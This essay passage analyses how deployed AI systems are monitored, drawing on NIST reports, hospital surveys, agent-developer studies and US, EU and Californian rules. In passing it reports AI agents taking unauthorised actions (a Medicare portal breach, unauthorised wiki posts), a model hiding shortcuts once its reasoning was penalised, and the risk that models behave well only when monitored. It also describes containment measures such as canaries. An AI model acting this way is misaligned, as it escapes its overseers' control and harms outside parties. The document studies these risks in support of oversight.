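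CAISI then held three online workshops in April and May, one for federal agency staff (33 attendees), one for invited experts from universities, companies and civil society (26), and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues put the total above 250 without explaining the difference. At the Consortium workshop, attendees wrote down their own categories before they saw CAISI's draft, so they were less likely to simply approve it. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the anonymous quotations in the report come from staff notes and shared documents.

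Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers. Staff searched the papers cited by the first ones, added suggestions from workshop attendees, and included only papers released by June 2025. Two reviewers then labelled each workshop statement by category and type of difficulty, a method called thematic coding. The team labelled excerpts from the papers in the same way. Rao and colleagues do not say how often the two reviewers chose the same label.

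Following citations backwards mostly finds work that people in the field already know. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that useful monitoring research may exist under another name, for instance in fields unrelated to AI.

### Difficulties that affect all monitoring

The report groups the problems that affect every category under five headings. One is a lack of trusted methods and tools. Attendees wanted standards, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring products. Another explained that each use of AI has its own measures, which makes it hard to build a single platform. For example, a clinic wants to count missed emergencies, while a bank might count wrong answers about interest rates.

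Poor visibility is another obstacle to monitoring. Besides the split logs and private accounts described earlier, attendees could not see what outside applications did with their data. Some did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. Tools for identifying individual AI agents would help organisations trace unexpected activity to its source, but they are still immature.

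The pace of change makes this worse. Vendors add AI features to products that an organisation already uses, sometimes before staff can check that the features comply with policy and can be monitored. Documentation falls behind too. According to one paper in the review, a technical standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

On incentives and culture, attendees said that customers must be willing to pay for monitoring and that companies have little reason to report incidents. They also mentioned Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect as ways in which measurement goes wrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people try to improve it, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where data are easy to get. For example, a clinic may be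 doing this if it reports response times every week but missed emergencies only once a year.

The last heading is resources. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, especially when an agent works on a task for hours. One cited paper predicts a "monitorability tax", meaning that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs so that people can still follow what an agent is doing. Qualified staff are also hard to hire. An attendee warned that an organisation without enough experts could have blind spots and too much confidence in its own monitoring.

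The problems under these headings may need different remedies. Research should help if organisations monitor badly because good methods do not exist, but better methods will change much less if the reason is that monitoring costs money and reveals embarrassing facts. The workshops produced evidence of both obstacles but did not show which matters more.

### Problems in each category

Rao and colleagues also list problems that belong to a single category. They call neglected areas gaps and known obstacles barriers, and acknowledge that the two overlap.

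| NIST category | Gaps and barriers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Comparing models systematically; setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift; finding good ground truth; tracking performance over long periods | 5 |
| Operational | Counting costs beyond computing; joining logs from scattered infrastructure | 2 |
| Human factors | Feedback loops between people and AI; what users intend and perceive; how they behave; who they are; little use of remotely collected usage data; the burden of gathering feedback | 6 |
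| Security | Detecting deceptive behaviour | 1 |
| Compliance | Tracking breaches of terms of service; following a changing mix of laws and policies | 2 |
| Large-scale impacts | Measuring benefits to people; recording widespread harm in incident logs; following the effects of open-weight models | 3 |

Human factors has the widest range of problems. It also made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature excerpts, which leaned more towards security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected the subject, which is plausible because people who run systems see confused users every day. One attendee asked how to document "interpretive drift", a gradual change in people's behaviour as they get used to a system. Another pointed out that the stakes change if the users turn out to be children. Asking users directly is difficult because people tend to ignore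 pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Vadlamani and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on auditing. They find no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together, and say it is unclear where an evaluation should start. But they took their list of audit targets from the NIST report, so their agreement is only partly independent.

Security has only one entry because Rao and colleagues moved the reporting of incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities, which attendees discussed at length, to the problems that affect all categories. The remaining entry is the worry that a model might behave well only while it detects a monitor. The single entry therefore does not mean that security monitoring is nearly solved.

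Operational and compliance monitoring drew the fewest excerpts. Operational monitoring may have drawn few because ordinary software tools already do much of it, or because few attendees ran servers. Of the 157 people at the large workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers, about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, and about 24 as providers of computing or hosting, though they could choose several roles. A group with more engineers and lawyers might have produced a different distribution of excerpts.

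People who discussed functionality mostly knew what they wanted to measure and asked how to measure it, whereas people who discussed compliance asked what to look for. One attendee said that many organisations do not check whether customers have modified a model to produce child sexual abuse material, a use that terms of service forbid.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The report groups its open questions by purpose, responsibility, scope, cadence and method. Attendees asked who should monitor a system, who must repair it, and when an AI feature inside a commercial product becomes too minor to be worth monitoring. They also asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or after an event such as a new model version. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A paper in the literature review adds the question of when to stop evaluating a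 model.

Sequential tests let a clinic check its triage assistant's results every day without extra false alarms, so the cost of labels, rather than the number of checks, limits how much it can learn. No test determines who has to act when an alarm goes off. Attendees asked how to keep outside evaluators involved, because third-party evaluations often happen only once.

### What workshops can show

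A workshop is a good way to find out that a problem exists. Suppose 50 people speak, and each mentions every problem their organisation has. If a problem affects one organisation in 20, the chance that at least one speaker raises it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. For a problem that affects one in 200, the chance is about 22 per cent. The resulting list therefore probably includes the common problems and omits some rare ones, provided the speakers' organisations are typical of those that use AI.

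Workshop discussions are weak evidence of how common a problem is. Five remarks about drift may come from five companies or from one table, and a moderator's question can prompt all of them. The organisers also restricted the small workshops to people with insight into monitoring, so organisations that do no monitoring had little chance to be heard. The number of quotations in a category measures how much the participants talked about it in spring 2025. To learn how many organisations do a particular check, researchers need to ask each member of a defined population the same question.

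### Medical devices

The most quoted figure is that 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools have a surveillance plan. For this figure, Dolin and colleagues cite a review of the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 62 (9.0 per cent) contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

This finding is narrower than the version often repeated. A manufacturer could track complaints and accuracy carefully without mentioning it in a summary written to document its device's authorisation. All manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries, whatever their summaries contain. A summary may also describe a planned study that never takes place. The 9 per cent figure is good evidence that the public can seldom learn from these summaries how a manufacturer will monitor its device, but weak evidence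 of how many manufacturers do so.

A newer paper, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Only 28 (16.7 per cent) reported a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify the software and check the result. This figure does not show an increase from the earlier 9 per cent, because a plan for changes is different from a surveillance study. Fewer than a fifth of the devices disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Without those, a hospital has no published baseline to compare its own results with.

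### What US hospitals report

Hospitals have answered more direct questions about monitoring. The American Hospital Association sends hospital chief executives a yearly survey on information technology and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. In 2024, 2,253 of 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals (51.5 per cent) replied, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Hospitals that used predictive models reported whether they had evaluated the models for accuracy and for bias, and whether they had evaluated or monitored them after introduction.

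*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The table adds the survey's figures for hospitals that checked at least some and for those that answered "don't know".

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
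| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58.1% | 79% | 18% |

The same survey can therefore support a figure of either 79 or 58 per cent for the share of these hospitals that monitor their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that, in the 2023 answers, 61 per cent of hospitals with such models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked bias. Those figures are close to the table's first column, so they probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few models. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to check locally than those that used models for outpatient follow-up.

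Of the hospitals surveyed, 79 per cent monitored at least some models and 18 per cent did not know, so only about 3 per cent answered no. The "don't know" group may be the more worrying one, because the association had asked for the best-informed person at each hospital. Most hospitals said that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. That may mean thorough oversight, or that each body assumes another is doing the work. NIST's attendees could not settle the same question about responsibility.

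Even a clear yes reveals little about the quality of monitoring, because a hospital that compared one month of alerts with patients' records can give the same answer as one that tests every model weekly. Hospitals that neglect monitoring may also be less likely to return the survey. Analysts weight the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and similar traits, but they cannot observe diligence. If 58 per cent of the hospitals that replied monitored all or most of their models, compared with 30 per cent of those that did not reply, the true share would be about 44 per cent, assuming that both groups use AI equally often.

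These questions concerned predictive models, and hospitals have since moved quickly to generative ones. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey. They found that 77 per cent used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. About 73 per cent used it to write notes from recordings of consultations, and 32 per cent had a chatbot for patients, the closest equivalent to the clinic's assistant. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed.

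Richwine and colleagues studied adoption, the source of the tools and their uses, but did not measure local checks. The 2024 figures are not a reliable guide to these tools, because a drafted note, unlike a sepsis prediction, has no later outcome to confirm it, so someone has to check it against the recording. Among hospitals with a patient chatbot, 83 per cent got it only from sources other than the supplier of their record system, so different companies may hold the conversations and the medical outcomes.

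### Teams that build agents

The main evidence on agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 valid responses to an online survey. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot (NIST also counts pilots as deployment). All 47 survey questions were optional, so some have fewer than 86 answers.

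One study found that 74 per cent of deployed agents depended mainly on people for evaluation, supplemented by LLM judges and other methods. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on A/B tests or expert opinion instead. Suitable benchmarks are scarce, and feedback on whether an agent succeeded often arrives late.

This is less careless than it may look. In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half of the agents served the organisation's own employees. According to the interviews, people usually made the final decision on an agent's output. Someone who checks an insurance form before sending it is monitoring the agent, but if she corrects a mistake without recording it, her organisation learns nothing about how often the agent fails. The approach also depends on short tasks, because a person can follow ten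 steps but would struggle to follow an agent's work over a whole day.

The interviews also showed that a newer model can break a team's instructions and tests, because teams build these around the behaviour of one model. Benchmark scores would not reveal this problem. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones and treated a vendor's upgrade as a reason to monitor more closely, even if the new model was better on average.

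Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They recruited through Berkeley events, an online course, meetups and social media, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also set out to study successful deployments, which leaves out teams that abandoned an agent because nobody could tell whether it worked. With a random sample of 86, the 74 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, but that margin doesn't account for how these respondents came to take part. Inspecting deployed systems directly would give better evidence, and the researchers are pursuing this.

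Developers of the underlying models often know even less about how people use them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. Its 2024 edition, which Rao and colleagues quote, reports a persistent lack of information sharing, with developers unaware of how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and pass the information on. Legal exposure and trade secrets also discourage disclosure. Because the index measures only what companies publish, a company that monitored its customers' use closely but kept the results private would score no better than one that did no monitoring.

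### How mature the methods are

Evidence on monitoring methods does not always agree with evidence on practice. Statistical tests for predictive tools have known error rates, yet Dolin and colleagues call monitoring even these tools an unsolved challenge. The open problems they list include slow declines in performance within one group of patients.

In the table, "established" means that many organisations use a method routinely and understand how it fails. "Developing" means that some organisations have used it on live systems but there is no agreed standard. "Early" means that people still disagree about what to measure. The ratings describe the best available practice, and a small deployer may be well behind it.

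| Dimension | Maturity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Developing | Tests can state their false alarm rates, and hospitals can compare predictions with outcomes. But labels are often late or missing, and in the review by Naveed and colleagues only nine of 78 monitoring approaches had a formal evaluation in live production. |
| Operation | Established for outages, delays and errors | Logs, traces and alerts come from ordinary software, where engineers have long used them. They do not detect fluent wrong answers, and records remain split between companies. |
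| Inputs | Developing | Large developers can classify millions of conversations and have tested how accurately they do it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis, and private copies of open-weight models leave the developer no records. |
| Outputs | Developing | Reviewers and LLM judges can grade replies the same day. Each judge needs checking against people on its own task, and most teams with agents still depend mainly on human evaluation. |
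| Impact | Early | Trials can measure effects, but they are few, slow and hard to compare. Attendees at NIST's workshops were still asking how to define impact. |
| Security | Developing | Developers run filters and account investigations on live traffic and can measure how many requests they block. They cannot count the attacks they miss, and attackers adapt. |

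## Why government guidance says more about testing before release

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of step-by-step practices for testing language models. In March it published AI 800-4, the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues, which collects difficulties but recommends no method. Immature monitoring methods cannot fully explain the difference, because testing methods were unsettled too. In its announcement of the January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

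### US guidance on testing

AI 800-2 is about automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers that a program can mark. Its three parts cover choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The clinic could apply these steps to its 200 written cases. It would state its question (does the assistant put true emergencies in the top level?), fix the model version and the instructions, decide how many times to repeat each case, and report the score with a margin of error. A second clinic could follow the same steps and get a comparable figure. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

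Another report, AI 800-3, deals with the margin of error. In it, NIST presents generalised linear mixed models, which allow for the fact that some questions are harder than others. A simple model of this kind sets

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the language model's ability and b is how easy the question is. A model with a = 1.5 answers an average question (b = 0) correctly 82 per cent of the time and a hard one (b = −1.5) half the time. Using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that such methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For monitoring, by contrast, AI 800-4 lists the setting of baselines and thresholds as an unsolved problem.

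NIST also runs tests and helps others to build them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, a programme that began in July 2026 tests models on hidden datasets so that developers cannot train on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with NIST and has tested about 30 models on it. On 24 November the agency released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

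The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for most of this work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could find out what the models could do. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests both before release and after deployment. The tests after deployment count as monitoring under NIST's broad definition, but they don't involve observing people using the model.

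The November draft uses "SI" because an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and non-statutory documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order's text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change older documents, so readers looking for the center's guidance have to search under both names.

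### US guidance on monitoring

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, predates all of these drafts and already calls for organisations to monitor how an AI system and its components behave in production (Measure 2.4). It also calls for a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect users' comments, let people appeal against or override a decision, respond to incidents and retire the system (Manage 4.1). The clinic could write such a plan quickly, but the framework does not specify how many cases a doctor should check each month, or how large a fall in accuracy should stop the service.

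The Office of Management and Budget issued a binding rule for federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite it for agencies' continuous monitoring requirements. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, then keep monitoring it for unforeseen circumstances and for changes to the system, its data or its setting. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum gives testing and monitoring equal standing but leaves the choice of measures to each agency.

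The most concrete official advice on monitoring is mainly for agents that the public cannot use yet. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, according to National Law Review. Two of the practices concern detection. They advise organisations to define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They also advise organisations to keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs, attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent that has left its permitted area.

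The advice on recovery is equally specific. Before restarting an agent, the organisation should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the repair should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. This last rule is meant to prevent cases like Google's, where an accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model hide its shortcuts.

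The practices may also apply to deployers, and the clinic could use some of them. It could limit the assistant's access to the appointment book, store the book's log where the assistant can't access it, and add a fictitious patient whose record the assistant would have no legitimate reason to open. It could not preserve the model's weights or monitor the computers the model runs on, because the vendor controls both.

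The security company executive who wrote in TechRadar objects that the practices neglect organisations that agents have harmed. By his account, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document's main advice did not apply to them. His company sells security services to such organisations, but his objection does not depend on his figures, because a hospital or ministry affected by someone else's agent needs advice on recognising that agent in its logs.

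NIST plans to write more guidance on AI incidents, but its plan has no deadlines. Internal Report 8621, which NIST's *News & Updates* lists under 2 November, summarises the May workshop on them. NIST intends to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk reports that the revision may have two parts, one on attacks and one on other harm, a division NIST proposed at the workshop. NIST will also consider changing its guide on log management to cover events in a model's life, the origin of data, and evidence for investigations. It may develop common practices for tracing what an AI system did.

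Much of the American work on monitoring therefore starts from incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces this approach to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response practice. Incident response works much better for a breach or a runaway agent than for a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases, because the missed cases don't trigger a response.

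The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far only asked questions about how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. In September 2025, after three decades of authorising such devices, it invited comments on topics including which metrics and data sources to use, what should trigger a closer look and how clinicians' behaviour affects results. The agency said the request was not guidance.

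California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report one kind of monitoring result, a "critical safety incident", to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to get round its developer's controls if this materially increases such a risk. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody and did not involve deceiving OpenAI, so it would probably not have qualified.

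### Monitoring as a legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or sort emergency patients. Under Article 72, the provider must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, from deployers or other sources, and use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Other articles help produce some of this data. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and deployers must watch how the system operates, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

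The clinic might owe these duties itself, because it rents a general model and built the triage assistant around it. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The vendor would then be responsible for the model, and the clinic for collecting evidence that its triage is accurate.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical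 infrastructure or a widespread infringement. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device laws already require manufacturers to report injuries and deaths.

Few providers have to do any of this yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act shortly before the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. The amendment also replaced the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans with a duty to publish guidance. This gives providers more flexibility, but without a common form, authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

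The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Those standards also cover accuracy, data and documentation before sale, so the delay does not show that monitoring was the obstacle. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to fill part of the gap by publishing practical guides that grew out of a trial programme with companies. One of them, which is not binding, explains post-market monitoring.

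For the most capable general-purpose models, duties began earlier. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Measure 3.5 commits signatories to post-market monitoring, which means gathering information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether its risks remain acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and code repositories, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models.

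Even the Code gives more detail on testing than on monitoring. An appendix explains how companies should evaluate models, including how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities and what staff and computing resources evaluators need. The monitoring measure has no similar appendix explaining how many conversations to sample or how to check a classifier's error rate.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and issued requests for information on 29 August. A company that withholds information or supplies false information in reply to a formal request risks a fine. The Office can use such a request to obtain records that no outside researcher can see, but a developer that never measured how often its model misleads people in use has no figure to provide.

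### Why testing came first

A government has most influence over a company just before release, when the company wants a public contract, permission to sell a device, or good test results to show customers. After release, people depend on the product, so withdrawing it hurts them as well as the company. This explanation fits medical devices, whose makers must satisfy the FDA before they sell anything, better than it fits hosted language models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, so a regulator with good evidence could demand a similar change long after a launch. Governments are also large customers, and they can add conditions to existing contracts.

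How easy a measurement is to repeat probably matters more. Testing 30 models on DualChem's 600 questions produces 18,000 answers, which a program can collect and a second laboratory can check. Google's tutor trial in Sierra Leone needed 48 classrooms, eight weeks of lessons and the education ministry's support to produce one imprecise estimate for one product. An agency that has to defend its advice to many companies will find the benchmark easier to write about. But some monitoring is just as easy to repeat. A hospital can count missing inputs every day, and a government can recommend that without a trial.

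Companies also hold the logs, so a NIST scientist who can test a model through its public interface still cannot study a week of real conversations to find out which sampling method works. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the May workshop noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the records a customer needs after an incident. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. Lack of access to the logs limits what an agency can learn, but NIST could still publish useful guidance without them, such as sample clauses for these contracts.

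Privacy explains a narrower part of the lag. It is a serious obstacle to sharing what patients tell a chatbot, and differential privacy solves this only for large groups. But governments have also written little about data that raises few privacy concerns, such as error counts, model version numbers, and the number of times a safeguard intervened.

Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure and administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring. Competition is a good explanation of why companies do too little on their own, because a company that publishes its faults looks worse than one that does not. But it does not explain well why governments have not written guidance, which costs companies nothing until they follow it. If anything, competition is a reason for rules that bind every competitor equally.

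NIST's workshop participants could not agree on who should monitor a system. The EU legislature gave the main duty to the provider and supporting duties to the deployer. NIST can describe a division of labour but cannot impose one, because its publications are voluntary. Responsibility is therefore unclear partly because the matter is left to guidance.

The remaining explanation is that agencies lack validated methods to prescribe. This is true of much monitoring, especially of effects on people. But NIST drafted its benchmark practices while they were still preliminary and asked the public which were established and which were only emerging. It could have published a similar preliminary list for monitoring, starting with methods whose error rates statisticians already know how to calculate.

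Government guidance may also focus on testing because that is the work CAISI does. NIST bases AI 800-2 partly on CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models, and ExecutiveGov reports that the ten incident practices draw on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. The centre does not run a service with millions of users, so its staff can write from experience about preparing a benchmark or containing an agent, but much less easily about a slow fall in accuracy among older patients. No official has given this as a reason, but it would explain which subjects NIST has covered and which it has left open. It would also mean that practical monitoring guidance is more likely to come from organisations that operate AI systems, such as hospital networks and large federal agencies.

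### Which should come first

The argument for testing first is that some harms cannot be reversed. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, finding the conversation afterwards does not undo the release. A developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers, though it can correct a hosted model for everyone at once.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a fault harms ten people a day for a year unless someone stops it. A test before release would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, and monitoring would find it after 20 days. If the model is hosted, the developer then corrects it for everyone. If the model is open-weight, suppose the owners of 40 per cent of the copies never install the correction. The last row of the table assumes a single disaster on the first day instead of daily harm.

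| Expected harm | No checks | Test only | Monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (people harmed) | 3,650 | 1,825 | 200 | 100 |
| Open-weight model (people harmed) | 3,650 | 1,825 | 1,580 | 790 |
| One disaster on the first day (number of disasters) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a hosted model with a frequent, moderate fault, monitoring prevents far more harm than testing before release. For the open-weight model the two are about equally useful, and for the disaster only testing helps. These results depend on the assumption that a test finds half of all faults. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that a test finds it may be close to zero, and then neither testing nor monitoring prevents the disaster.

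The argument in the last row also assumes that a disaster gives no warning. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and wrote thousands of posts on a German wiki did little damage, but in both cases they behaved in ways that could have been far more harmful elsewhere. Monitoring that catches small incidents can therefore improve the next round of tests. The ten practices include recording near misses as well as incidents, which supports this use. The argument about irreversible harm is strong for deciding what must happen before a launch, but it is not a reason to stop monitoring afterwards.

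Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make the best-developed case for a government role in monitoring, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They argue that assessing AI's effects requires joining information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. Different organisations hold these three kinds of information. Drawing on reporting systems in other industries, they propose specific data that governments could collect.

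For example, the vendor of a triage assistant may know that its model handled two million conversations last year, while hospitals may know that they admitted 60 patients whom the assistant had told to stay at home. Only someone with both figures can calculate a rate of 3 admissions per 100,000 conversations and compare it with another vendor's. A health ministry could ask for both totals without reading any conversations, although somebody would still have to link each admission to the assistant's advice. The comparison is fair only if hospitals look equally hard for each vendor's errors.

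A central collection of detailed records would attract thieves and tempt governments that want to know what citizens ask a chatbot. Reporting would also be harder for small companies than for large ones. Companies may record less if they expect a regulator to read it, just as the Frontier Model Forum fears that reporting duties could discourage voluntary warnings. Asking for totals, version numbers and incident records rather than conversations largely addresses the privacy objection, but does less about the incentive to record little.

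Governments could also investigate particular failures without collecting routine data. According to ExecutiveGov, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board, with no power to regulate, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. Such a board could find out why an agent entered a government server. It would be less suited to harms that show up only when thousands of cases are compared, because there may be no single event to investigate.

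Officials elsewhere have started to pay more attention to detection. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its approach to AI incident response on the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and argues that organisations need better ways of both preventing and detecting them. It adds two criteria for evaluating AI systems: whether people can observe what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. Buyers can check both before deployment, which makes them a practical link between testing and monitoring.

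### Where the law is ahead of the methods

Gauci, in *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary from Malta on AI 800-4, writes about the gap between regulation and technical capability. The gap is wider for some duties than for others:

| Legal duty | What a company must be able to find out | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72: judge continued compliance | Whether the system is still accurate enough | Sound tests exist, but the correct answers often arrive late or never |
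| AI Act, Article 73: report a serious incident after finding a likely causal link | Whether the system contributed to one person's harm | A trace may show it for an agent's action; for advice that a doctor also considered, it is often a matter of judgment |
| AI Act, Article 73: report breaches of fundamental rights | Whether a system treats a group unfairly | Comparing groups can show it, but usually no individual case does |
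| Code of Practice, Measure 3.5: track a model's effects | What people do with the model's answers | Field studies can measure this for a few uses, and private copies leave the developer no records |
| California's act: report deception that gets round controls | Whether a model is deliberately evading its monitors | Monitors of reasoning and internal activity help, but developers do not consider them reliable enough alone |

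These duties can be useful even when the methods are uncertain. EU law required manufacturers to monitor medical devices before anyone had agreed how to measure drift in an AI tool, and hospitals and manufacturers have learned from the reports. A duty can also create a market for better tools. But these duties are hard to enforce. An authority can easily check whether a provider has a monitoring plan, but without an accepted method it cannot easily tell whether the plan would miss too much.

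That weakness also affects the reporting deadlines. The 15 days in Article 73 start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and California's start at discovery. A developer that reviews its agents' records every day may have to report within weeks of a failure, while one that reviews them twice a year may lawfully report months later. Neither deadline would have covered the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. In the EU, Article 72 is meant to prevent such delays by requiring providers to monitor their systems. Its success will depend on how often the Commission, in its guidance, tells them to check and how many cases it tells them to review.
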